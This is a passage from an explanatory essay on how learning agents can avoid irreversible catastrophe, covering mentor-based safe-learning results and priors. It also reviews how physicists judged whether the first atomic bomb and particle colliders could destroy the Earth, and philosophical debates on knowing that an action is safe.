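The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life we find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It knows only what the mentor did when asked. Advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance d, its chance of surviving the round differs from the mentor's by at most L × d, for some constant L.

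Even so, an agent that asks less and less often is in general almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To prove this, suppose each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and the agent has two actions. Divide the line into equal sections. In each section, one action is safe. The other has no risk at the section's edges, but its risk rises towards the middle as steeply as L allows. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the rest.

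With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions has no advice about at least 9,000 of the sections, where it can only guess. It will guess wrong in about 450,000 rounds, with an average risk of death of 1 in 40,000 per wrong guess. Its chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. The mentor, who knows the safe action everywhere, is certain to survive.

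If there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent could be wrong every time and still survive with a probability of about 61% or more. For the proof to work, the number of sections must grow faster than the number of questions as T grows, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Both conditions can be met whenever the share of rounds with a question shrinks to zero.

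The mentor in this proof follows no pattern that the agent could learn. Suppose instead that a robot comes across gaps in the floor, and knows that its mentor jumps every gap below a certain width and walks around the others, but not what that width is. If the mentor jumps a gap of 40 centimetres and walks around one of 60, the robot is unsure only about the widths in between, and each time it asks the mentor about one of those, the range narrows.

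Plaut and colleagues prove that both regret and the rate of questions go to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of answers. The rules about gaps have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule jumps the wider of two gaps and walks around the narrower one. The theorem holds if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are random enough that an adversary can't precisely target the agent's weak points. If an adversary can choose the situations exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

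The agent that achieves this combines two methods. First, it keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, lowers the weights of those that prove wrong, and usually acts on a policy drawn according to the weights. This limits how many mistakes it makes. Second, it asks the mentor whenever it has never seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar enough situation, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be. It also asks at random occasionally, which keeps the weights accurate.

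The agent may need a very long time to become independent. If n measurements describe a situation, the upper bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Cutting that bound to a tenth takes a million times as many rounds with one measurement and 10⁴² times as many with ten.

Regret is also measured against the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can have no regret and still be doomed. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better not to use the agent for a task if nobody can find a mentor who is almost always safe.

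### When actions are irreversible

In that model, the agent only has to survive. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to worlds where each action affects the next state, some changes are permanent, and the agent also has to earn rewards. They compare the agent's rewards with those of a mentor who starts in the same state and acts independently. If the agent falls into a trap on its first step, everything the mentor goes on to earn counts against it, which is a stricter standard than Mentee's.

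Once the agent has an action in mind, it looks for the nearest state in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If that state is too far from its current one, the agent asks again. Otherwise, it acts on its own. An agent with more steps ahead of it requires a closer match.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average regret per step and the rate at which it asks questions both go to zero, under conditions like those in the earlier paper. They also show that any agent that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier model does well here, since its total regret is at most T + 1 times its regret there. Roughly, each mistake has a small chance of sending the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone. If these chances add up to almost nothing over the whole run, the agent will probably get about as much reward as the mentor.

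This agent is guaranteed only to match its mentor, whereas Kosoy's can learn the best policy from a mentor who is safe but mediocre. But the later result allows infinitely many states, while Kosoy's world has finitely many, so an agent there could ask about every one given enough time.

It also requires the agent to recognise perfectly when a state is unfamiliar, which is still a major unsolved problem in machine learning. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3.1 millimetres usually carries about the same risk of cancer as one of 3 millimetres. But if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, an agent that compared only sizes would mistakenly treat the larger spot as familiar. The robot in the corridor has a similar problem if two doors look the same to its camera and only one has a floor behind it.

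### Nobody to ask

A mentor may be too expensive, or too far away to answer in time. Liaw and Plaut's agent has no mentor. It can only follow its routine or abstain for a reward of 0, so it has no good policy when every situation is very unfamiliar.

Liaw and Plaut also prove an impossibility result about agents that try the routine once to see what happens. Suppose a situation lies at distance 2 from familiar ones with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, and that the routine gives a reward of 1 − d at distance d. Each distance adds 1 to the average, so the average distance is infinite. An agent that always follows the routine in the first round therefore has an infinite expected loss from that round alone. To avoid this, an agent has to consider how unfamiliar the situation is before deciding whether to follow the routine.

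Under Liaw and Plaut's rule, an agent with T rounds ahead abstains in every situation farther than about ln T from familiar ones. It divides the nearer situations into small cells and follows the routine in each cell until the rewards show that the routine does harm there. After that, it always abstains in that cell. If situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero.

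With a million rounds ahead, ln T is about 14. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a mistake inside that range loses at most about 14 points, which the agent has plenty of time to recover. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every case, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. But an agent that dies loses all its remaining rounds, however many there are. A forager who applied the rule to mushrooms would eat any that looked fairly familiar, and stop only after bad results.

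Someone also gave the agent in this model a routine that works in familiar situations, a limit on how fast things get worse, and a way to abstain that is always safe. A robot halfway through an operation might have no safe way to abstain.

### Where the mentor's knowledge comes from

Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is a modest requirement, at least in tasks that people can do, because people already have it. Passing it on is harder, because much of it is intuitive and difficult to write down. But people must have learned it somehow, and they can't have done so by taking the fatal actions themselves.

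An agent can learn some of what it lacks by watching whether others die. Suppose ten robots stand in front of the two buttons, and they know that a button that kills one of them would kill any of them. If one robot presses a button, it has an even chance of dying, but either way the other nine learn which button is safe. A group of any size therefore needs to lose at most one member. The proof that no policy does well in both worlds is about a single robot with a single life.

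A group needs more tries to test for a smaller risk. If others make the 3,000 or so tries needed to test for a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the risk is exactly that, about three of them will die. The observer runs no risk and sees both the deaths and the successes. But it must count everyone who tries, not just those who return. If 100 robots go through a door and 60 come back, all 60 will report that they were fine. The observer must also be like those it watches in the ways that affect survival. A robot learns nothing about its own chances from watching a bird step off a cliff and fly away.

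Other knowledge is inborn. In 1960 the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described experiments with a sheet of glass over a steep drop. Newborn goats and chicks less than a day old stayed off the glass above the drop, though none of them had ever fallen off anything. Animals that walked over edges left fewer descendants, so later generations tended to inherit the caution of those that kept away, which works like a prior shaped by many earlier deaths.

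Inheritance and learning from others can work together. In the 1980s, the psychologists Susan Mineka and Michael Cook showed that rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory had little fear of snakes until they watched other monkeys react to snakes with terror. The laboratory monkeys learned this fear without seeing another monkey die. When the researchers edited videos to make the monkeys on screen seem terrified of flowers, the watching monkeys didn't learn to fear flowers. They seem to have inherited a readiness to learn some fears from others.

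Parents also supply knowledge by changing the world the child explores. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents try for years to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. A gate at the top of the stairs lets a toddler learn about falling from the bottom step. By the time the parents remove the gate, the child should be able to recognise, for the rest of its life, which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of parenting too.

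All of these answers work for the individual. A child who stays away from cliffs knows something true about them without having tested it. But these answers don't explain how anyone first found out, because the child learned from a parent, who learned from earlier generations. That knowledge can begin with a population in which some died and others didn't, or with accidents that hurt without killing, so there need not have been a mentor who knew from the start. Plaut and colleagues mention that someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful afterwards, a case their model doesn't cover.

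### Dangers the mentor never met

An agent can stay safe by copying a mentor who doesn't know why their own actions are safe. Suppose a caretaker always takes the stairs out of habit and doesn't know that the lift cable is about to snap. A robot that copies the caretaker will also take the stairs. But if the robot chooses for itself while the caretaker watches for mistakes, the caretaker will let it step into the lift. Cohen and Hutter warn of this risk for systems that rely on a person to intervene. People may never carry out a complicated and dangerous series of actions themselves, yet fail to recognise when a machine has begun one.

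It is worse if the mentor takes the dangerous action and gets lucky. Suppose a mentor, unaware of the danger, safely crosses the bridge that has a 5% chance of collapsing each time. Kosoy's agent assumes that its mentor never takes such risks, so it rules out every hypothesis in which the bridge is a trap. From then on, it will cross whenever that seems useful, no matter how often.

People have taught each other lethal habits. In the 1910s and 1920s, American factories employed young women to paint watch dials with luminous radium paint, and instructors showed them how to shape the brush with their lips. The work did no obvious harm at first, but several of the women had died by the end of the 1920s. Asking more questions wouldn't have helped a new worker whose instructor believed the paint was safe.

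Inherited fear has the same gap. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so people don't fear a room full of it. Animals on remote islands often lost their fear of large predators because there were none, and they let the first sailors walk up and kill them.

A population can fill such gaps in an agent's knowledge only if someone survives to connect the deaths with their cause. If one of the ten robots pressed a button that blew up the whole building, the other nine would be destroyed too, so none of them could learn to avoid the button.

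## How have people judged experiments that might have killed everyone?

Some physics experiments have resembled the button that might blow up the whole building. Scientists had to judge whether the experiments might destroy all life on Earth before anyone had tried them.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, when American physicists were starting to design an atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can release energy by fusing. If fusion started by the bomb heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction could spread around the planet. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", a remark quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting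 the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Physicists on the project calculated that the air would not ignite, and in July 1945 they exploded the first bomb in the New Mexico desert. The flash lasted longer than James Conant, another of the project's leaders, had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. A fusion reaction can spread only if a region of very hot air gains energy faster than it radiates it away, so they compared the two rates. The region gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse and the fragments heat the air around them. It loses energy when the hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation when they fly past other nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes.

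Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that hit each other would fuse, that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and that all this energy would stay where it was released. Even so, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter. The ratio was only about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees.

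No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. To heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius, a bomb would have had to split about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium and put all the energy into that air. The New Mexico bomb split about 1 kilogram, and the report estimated that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available for this. In a larger fireball, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off more of their energy, which would stop the reaction after a few hundred metres.

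The report considered only a simple spreading fire and left open a remote chance that some more complicated form of burning could sustain itself. Even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the fire to spread, but called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

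The safety factor of 1.6 came from assumptions that greatly overstated the danger, so it was less worrying than it would have been as a best estimate. The larger doubt was whether the three physicists had thought of everything. As far as anyone knew, no natural event had ever made air that hot, so they had nothing to check their calculation against.

### Collisions that have already happened

Physicists who build particle colliders do have something to check against. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes gold nuclei together. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, mostly collides protons. Before each machine started, people worried about three ways in which it might destroy the Earth:

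- A collision might create a microscopic black hole that swallows matter until it has consumed the planet.
- Empty space might not be in its lowest energy state. A violent enough collision might then create a bubble of lower-energy space, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
- A collision might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter.

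According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, the physicist Frank Wilczek called the strangelet disaster "not plausible", but more and more questions about RHIC appeared in the media. Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a full review, which became *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues.

Part of their answer concerned cosmic rays, fast particles that have been hitting every object in space for billions of years. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated how many cosmic rays have hit the Earth with at least the force of an LHC collision. A cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to hit a stationary proton as violently as two LHC protons hit each other. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ particles with at least this energy strike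 each square centimetre of the Earth per second. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so about 250,000 of them hit it every second, or more than 3 × 10²² in 4.5 billion years.

Ellis and colleagues expected each of the LHC's two largest detectors to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme's collisions about 100,000 times on the Earth. They have done the same about a billion times on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and about 10³¹ times in the visible universe.

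These numbers limit the risk. Suppose one complete LHC programme has an unknown probability q of destroying the object where it takes place. By the rule of three, N harmless programmes put q below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For the Sun's billion, that is 3 in a billion. This limit holds whether the danger is a strangelet or something nobody has imagined, because anything the collisions can produce, they have already produced many times. Like the agent that relies on a limit to the wind, physicists can therefore limit the risk without predicting what will happen or knowing all the laws that apply at such energies.

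But the calculation depends on three assumptions: that the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every way that affects the danger, that a disaster would leave signs we could recognise, and that we could survive it to see them. Even comparing how violent the two kinds of collision are requires special relativity. The *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, an opinion on the LHC's safety by CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, points out that experiments have tested that theory accurately at similar speeds.

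### Black holes that would pass through the Earth

When a cosmic ray hits a stationary particle, the products keep moving at nearly the speed of light, but the head-on beams in a collider can produce something much slower, which the Earth's gravity might trap. The Earth's survival of cosmic rays would then be weak evidence that colliders are safe, because any black holes the rays made might have passed through the planet.

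Giddings and Mangano studied this possibility in detail in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). In ordinary general relativity, the LHC can't produce black holes. Some theories with extra dimensions allow it, but physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted. Nobody has observed this process directly, so Giddings and Mangano assumed for the sake of argument that it doesn't happen.

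Black holes with an electric charge would lose energy as they passed through matter. The Earth would stop the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones, so the survival of both is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. Neutral black holes could pass through both. No known theory allows a black hole to lose its charge without evaporating, because the two processes rest on similar quantum principles. Giddings and Mangano still considered the case of neutral black holes that don't evaporate.

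Giddings and Mangano considered white dwarfs, which pack roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. These stars are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. How fast a trapped black hole would grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions would make gravity stronger than Newton's law predicts. They assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a white dwarf.

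- If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's lifetime to do noticeable harm to the Earth.
- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see and know to be at least a billion years old.

These ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one. Giddings and Mangano didn't need to know how many extra dimensions exist or what happens inside a black hole, because a black hole's growth depends mainly on how matter behaves at much larger distances.

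Giddings and Mangano still needed to know that enough cosmic rays reach the surfaces of white dwarfs. Strong magnetic fields can weaken cosmic rays on the way in, and cosmic rays made of heavy nuclei would produce fewer black holes than protons with the same total energy. They allowed for the fields and assumed heavy nuclei, although the evidence increasingly pointed to protons. CERN's committee accepted the argument as it applied to the LHC but said it would need more work before it could cover much more powerful colliders.

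### Strangelets and the Moon

For strangelets, the Moon is a better test than the Earth. Cosmic rays that reach the Earth mostly hit light nuclei in the air, and those collisions are unlikely to produce strange matter. The Moon has almost no atmosphere, and its surface contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays have collided with iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. They expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

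A strangelet created on the Moon would be moving fast, and collisions in the soil would probably tear it apart before it came to rest. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by counting only one in a million of the lunar collisions, which leaves 10²². None of them has turned the Moon into strange matter, so they put the risk from RHIC's whole lifetime below

(2 × 10¹¹) / 10²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

The result is very different if the natural collisions have to match RHIC's more closely.

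| Collisions counted on the Moon | Upper limit on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in 100 billion |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | no limit |

Jaffe and colleagues took the first row most seriously because they expected lower energies to be more likely to produce strangelets, and iron to be nearly as likely to do so as gold. But these expectations are judgements about the physics, and counting collisions was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

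If collisions create strangelets only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, none would survive on the Moon but all could survive at RHIC, so the Moon provides no limit on the risk. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, made this assumption and looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. New stars would sweep up the resulting strangelets and then explode. Dar and his colleagues used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the risk from RHIC below 2 in 100 million. This limit fails if strangelets last long enough to stop in matter at RHIC (about a ten-millionth of a second) but decay before a star can form around them.

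Dar and colleagues conceded that one can always invent a hypothesis that defeats such an argument. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) found further possible flaws, but noted that they don't affect the theoretical reasons for thinking dangerous strangelets don't exist.

Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on those reasons. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last, it would have to be negatively charged, and heavy-ion collisions would have to produce it. They considered each of these unlikely, and compared creating a cold, dense strangelet in a hot collision to making an ice cube in a furnace. Their argument is a good case for starting RHIC, but it depends on physicists knowing roughly how nature behaves, so RHIC would have failed a standard that required safety in every possible world.

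### What survivors can't see

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security, because survivors' records are biased.

People judged the risk from black holes and strangelets by looking at objects whose destruction we would probably have survived. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. This method doesn't work for bubbles of lower-energy space, because they expand at the speed of light and we would see a distant star's destruction only when the bubble reached us.

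For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose bubbles destroy a typical region of space once per billion years on average. A region then has an e^(−9.1) chance, or about 1 in 9,000, of lasting 9.1 billion years. It would be about 60 times as likely to last 5 billion years, so most observers should live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once per billion years.

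They then used a suggestion in the RHIC review that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. From this, they calculated that the annual risk from accelerators is less than 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.

The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's formation date is usually no evidence about such risks. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If planets face the same risk per year whenever they form, a late planet is as likely as an early one to last long enough for observers to evolve. This objection doesn't seem to affect the argument about bubbles, because a bubble that passed through before the Earth formed would have prevented life here. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for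 bubbles.

Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. He wrote that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the RHIC review supports a factor of only 10, which would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion. Those assumptions seem unlikely, but anyone claiming a risk below 1 in a trillion would have to show that the chance of their being true is far smaller than that, and nobody had done so.

### When the safety argument is wrong

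Kent's objection applies to any very small estimate of risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed the general problem as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A report calculates only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

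As an illustration, suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. These numbers are invented, but they give

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's figure. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more impressive number in the report would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar point about a talk in which Mangano put the risk of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

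Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. An estimate from a statistical model was that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious errors are probably more common than retractions. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that a mistake can kill.

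An argument can fail in its theory, its calculations or its model. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because no theory of the time included radioactivity. The Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The most alarming of these errors happened at Los Alamos, the laboratory that produced the 1946 report on the atmosphere. In 1954 its designers expected a bomb called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

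Arguments that colliders are safe are just as vulnerable to error. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their upper limit on the probability of disaster at RHIC. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance that at least one is wrong is 0.3%, more than 100,000 times the limit. Ord and colleagues also point out that RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety report had ignored the survivor problem.

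Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from it, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no good argument for a number that low, so they said the existing safety report shouldn't be the final word.

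### Objections to the formula

When a report puts the risk at one in a billion, a flaw in it could mean that the true risk is far higher but only slightly lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. With a stated risk of 40%, a flaw might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

No argument is certain to be free of flaws, but Ord and colleagues point out that several independent arguments can make the remaining risk very small. If three such arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. They praise Giddings and Mangano for combining three arguments: any black holes the collider made should evaporate, those that didn't should keep their charge, and dangerous neutral ones would already have destroyed dense stars that we still see. The first two rest on similar principles, though, so one mistake could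 defeat both. Ord and colleagues also recommend that a second team try to prove that the danger is real. Four of the five physicists who wrote the LHC safety report worked at CERN, which runs the collider.

A more serious worry is that the formula might forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection called "Pascal's mugging", that anyone could block any action by claiming it might cause a large enough disaster. The pencil reply doesn't fully answer this objection, because someone who describes how a collider could destroy the Earth has given a reason to fear running it without giving a similar reason to fear leaving it off.

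Ord and colleagues accept that their formula also applies to their own paper, but they calculate that this makes surprisingly little difference. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that the risk is one in a million, the overall risk is still about one in 10 million.

The hardest number to justify is the risk if the safety argument is flawed. In the illustration, it was 1 in 1,000. If it were 1 in 10, the total risk would be 1 in 10,000, and if it were one in a billion, the total would stay at one in a billion. Retraction rates can't be used to estimate this number, because most mistakes in a safety argument don't make the danger real. Jaffe and colleagues noted, for example, that an assumption can invalidate the lunar limit without making RHIC any more likely to produce a strangelet. The other reasons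 for doubting that dangerous strangelets exist would remain. Someone who trusts those reasons can defend a very low number, but Ord and colleagues are right that it needs its own justification.

The LHC has collided protons since 2009 without destroying the Earth. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the risk had been one in a million.

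## If an agent cannot be certain, how should it act?

The physicists who approved the colliders accepted a risk they could not prove was zero. Every agent does the same whenever it acts, because surviving all its past actions does not guarantee that the next one is safe.

### A world that fits everything so far

Suppose a robot has walked down the same corridor 1,000 times without harm. It could have seen and done exactly the same things in a world where a charge under the floor explodes on walk 1,001. We can construct such a world for any agent, history and action by keeping everything that has happened and adding a law that makes the action lethal if the agent takes it next. As with the two unknown buttons, the agent can't tell the lethal world from the harmless one until it acts.

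Everything the robot has observed was equally probable in both worlds, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged from the prior. Surviving walk 1,001 would rule out a charge set for that walk, but not one set for walk 1,002.

An open-minded agent gives some weight to every world of this kind. AIXI's prior, M, does so for every world that a computer could simulate. *The New AI* states the property that ensures this. For every computable world μ, there is a positive constant c_μ such that

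M(x) ≥ c_μ μ(x)

for every string of inputs x. We can think of c_μ as the weight that μ starts with. Since M(x) is at most 1, μ keeps a share of at least c_μ μ(x) of the total probability, which stays above zero as long as the inputs are possible in μ.

To judge whether doubts like these are too small to matter, the robot has to add up the weights of all the worlds in which the next walk kills it, and the total depends heavily on its prior. A single lethal world can have very little weight. For example, if it takes 50 more bits to describe the corridor with the charge than the one without it, the lethal world has about a quadrillionth of the harmless world's weight.

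As with any run of safe tries, a robot that believes every walk carries the same unknown risk, and starts out treating every value of it as equally likely, puts the risk of the next walk at 1/(n + 2) after n safe ones. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* compares this with a prior that sets aside some weight for the hypothesis that exceptions never happen. If "never" starts with half the weight, the risk of the next walk is

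1/(n + 2)².

After seeing exactly the same things on 1,000 safe walks, one robot puts the risk at about 1 in 1,000 and the other at about 1 in a million.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that we can treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for 3 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's warning about survivors' records applies here too, although the paper's argument is stronger for dangers that would have left traces without killing everyone.

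An agent may also have good reasons to give some worlds a probability of zero. Both robots in the corridor did this by assuming that the risk is the same on every walk, which excludes a charge set for walk 1,001. The agent on the cliff path excluded gusts above a certain strength, and could then be certain that some of its moves were safe. But evidence cannot raise a probability of zero, so an agent that has excluded the actual world can never learn that it is in that world.

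An agent can even exclude a world by accident, with a prior that seems to leave everything open. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) discusses this for the prior that treats every value as equally likely. That prior gives a probability of zero to the hypothesis that the chance of death is exactly zero, because zero is a single point on a continuous scale. A robot with this prior could walk safely down the corridor a trillion times without coming to believe that the walk never kills. It could settle for a weaker claim, such as that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, or it could give "never" some probability from the start. If that probability starts at one half, it reaches 1,001/1,002 after 1,000 safe walks, and further safe walks keep raising it towards 1 without reaching it.

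A prior can make an agent certain, but only by assuming that the worlds it excludes are not the real one. If the agent admits that this assumption may be wrong, it must again assign a small probability to death, just as the chance of a flawed safety argument raised the estimated risk from colliders.

### Knowing without being certain

Perhaps knowledge doesn't require certainty. People say they know that a glass of water won't kill them even if they haven't tested it for poison. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, most philosophers who study knowledge accept fallibilism, the view that no evidence for a belief is conclusive, and most of them still think we know many things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) describes a version in which a person knows something fallibly if the justification for it gives it a probability below 1.

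On this view, "I know this will not kill me" can be true even if the speaker's evidence leaves a one-in-a-billion chance of death, but only if the action won't in fact kill. If someone poisoned the water, the drinker never knew it was safe, however good the evidence. An agent therefore can't tell whether it knows an action is safe just by checking how strong its evidence is.

Fallibilists also have to explain the sentence "I know this will not kill me, but it might", which sounds like a contradiction. Some philosophers say the sentence is misleading rather than contradictory. Stoutenburg argues in *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically* that their explanations fail and that it is reasonable to conclude such sentences really are contradictory.

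It is also hard to say how much evidence is enough for knowledge. Someone with one of ten million lottery tickets is almost certain to lose, but most people would deny that the ticket holder knows this before the draw. The philosopher John Hawthorne wrote a book about this puzzle, *Knowledge and Lotteries*. According to a review of it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, we enter such a lottery just by being alive, and the "winners" die of a heart attack.

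Speaks (2006), in *The Lottery Paradox*, sets out the puzzle with one of Hawthorne's examples. Hawthorne is inclined to say he knows that he will spend part of the summer in Syracuse. It follows that he won't die of a heart attack next week. But he is not inclined to say that he knows this, because a few apparently healthy people do die that way. Speaks lists three possible responses, and each has consequences for an agent that wants to know whether an action will kill it:

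- Hawthorne doesn't know that he will be in Syracuse. By the same reasoning, an agent never knows that it will survive an action, and hardly anyone knows what they will be doing next week.
- Hawthorne does know that he won't have a heart attack. An agent can then know that an action won't kill it because the odds are good enough. Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, are tempted by the same answer for lottery tickets.
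- Hawthorne knows where he will be, but can't use this to learn that he won't have a heart attack. An agent could then know that it will be home by evening without knowing that the journey won't kill it, even though one follows from the other.

The second response is the most attractive for an agent that has to act, but it leads to a problem when the agent acts many times. Suppose a robot will take 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of killing it, and will in fact survive them all. If good odds are enough for knowledge, the robot can know of each step that the step won't kill it. It could then combine this knowledge to conclude that it will survive all 1,000, although the probability of that is only about 37%.

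People also expect that if they know something, it is rational to act as if it were true. *A Cumulative Case Argument* gives this as one reason to think that knowledge must be infallible. If knowledge allowed some chance of error, someone who knew that a lottery ticket would lose could reasonably sell it for one cent, and an electrician who knew that a wire was dead could reasonably touch it for one cent.

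Hawthorne is sympathetic to the view that whether people know something depends partly on what they have at stake. A glance at a switch may be enough for someone to know that the lamp is off, but not if they are about to touch the wire. This view fits the fact that people check more carefully before they risk their lives. However, as a reviewer objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it is odd if two people with the same evidence can differ in what they know just because one has more to lose.

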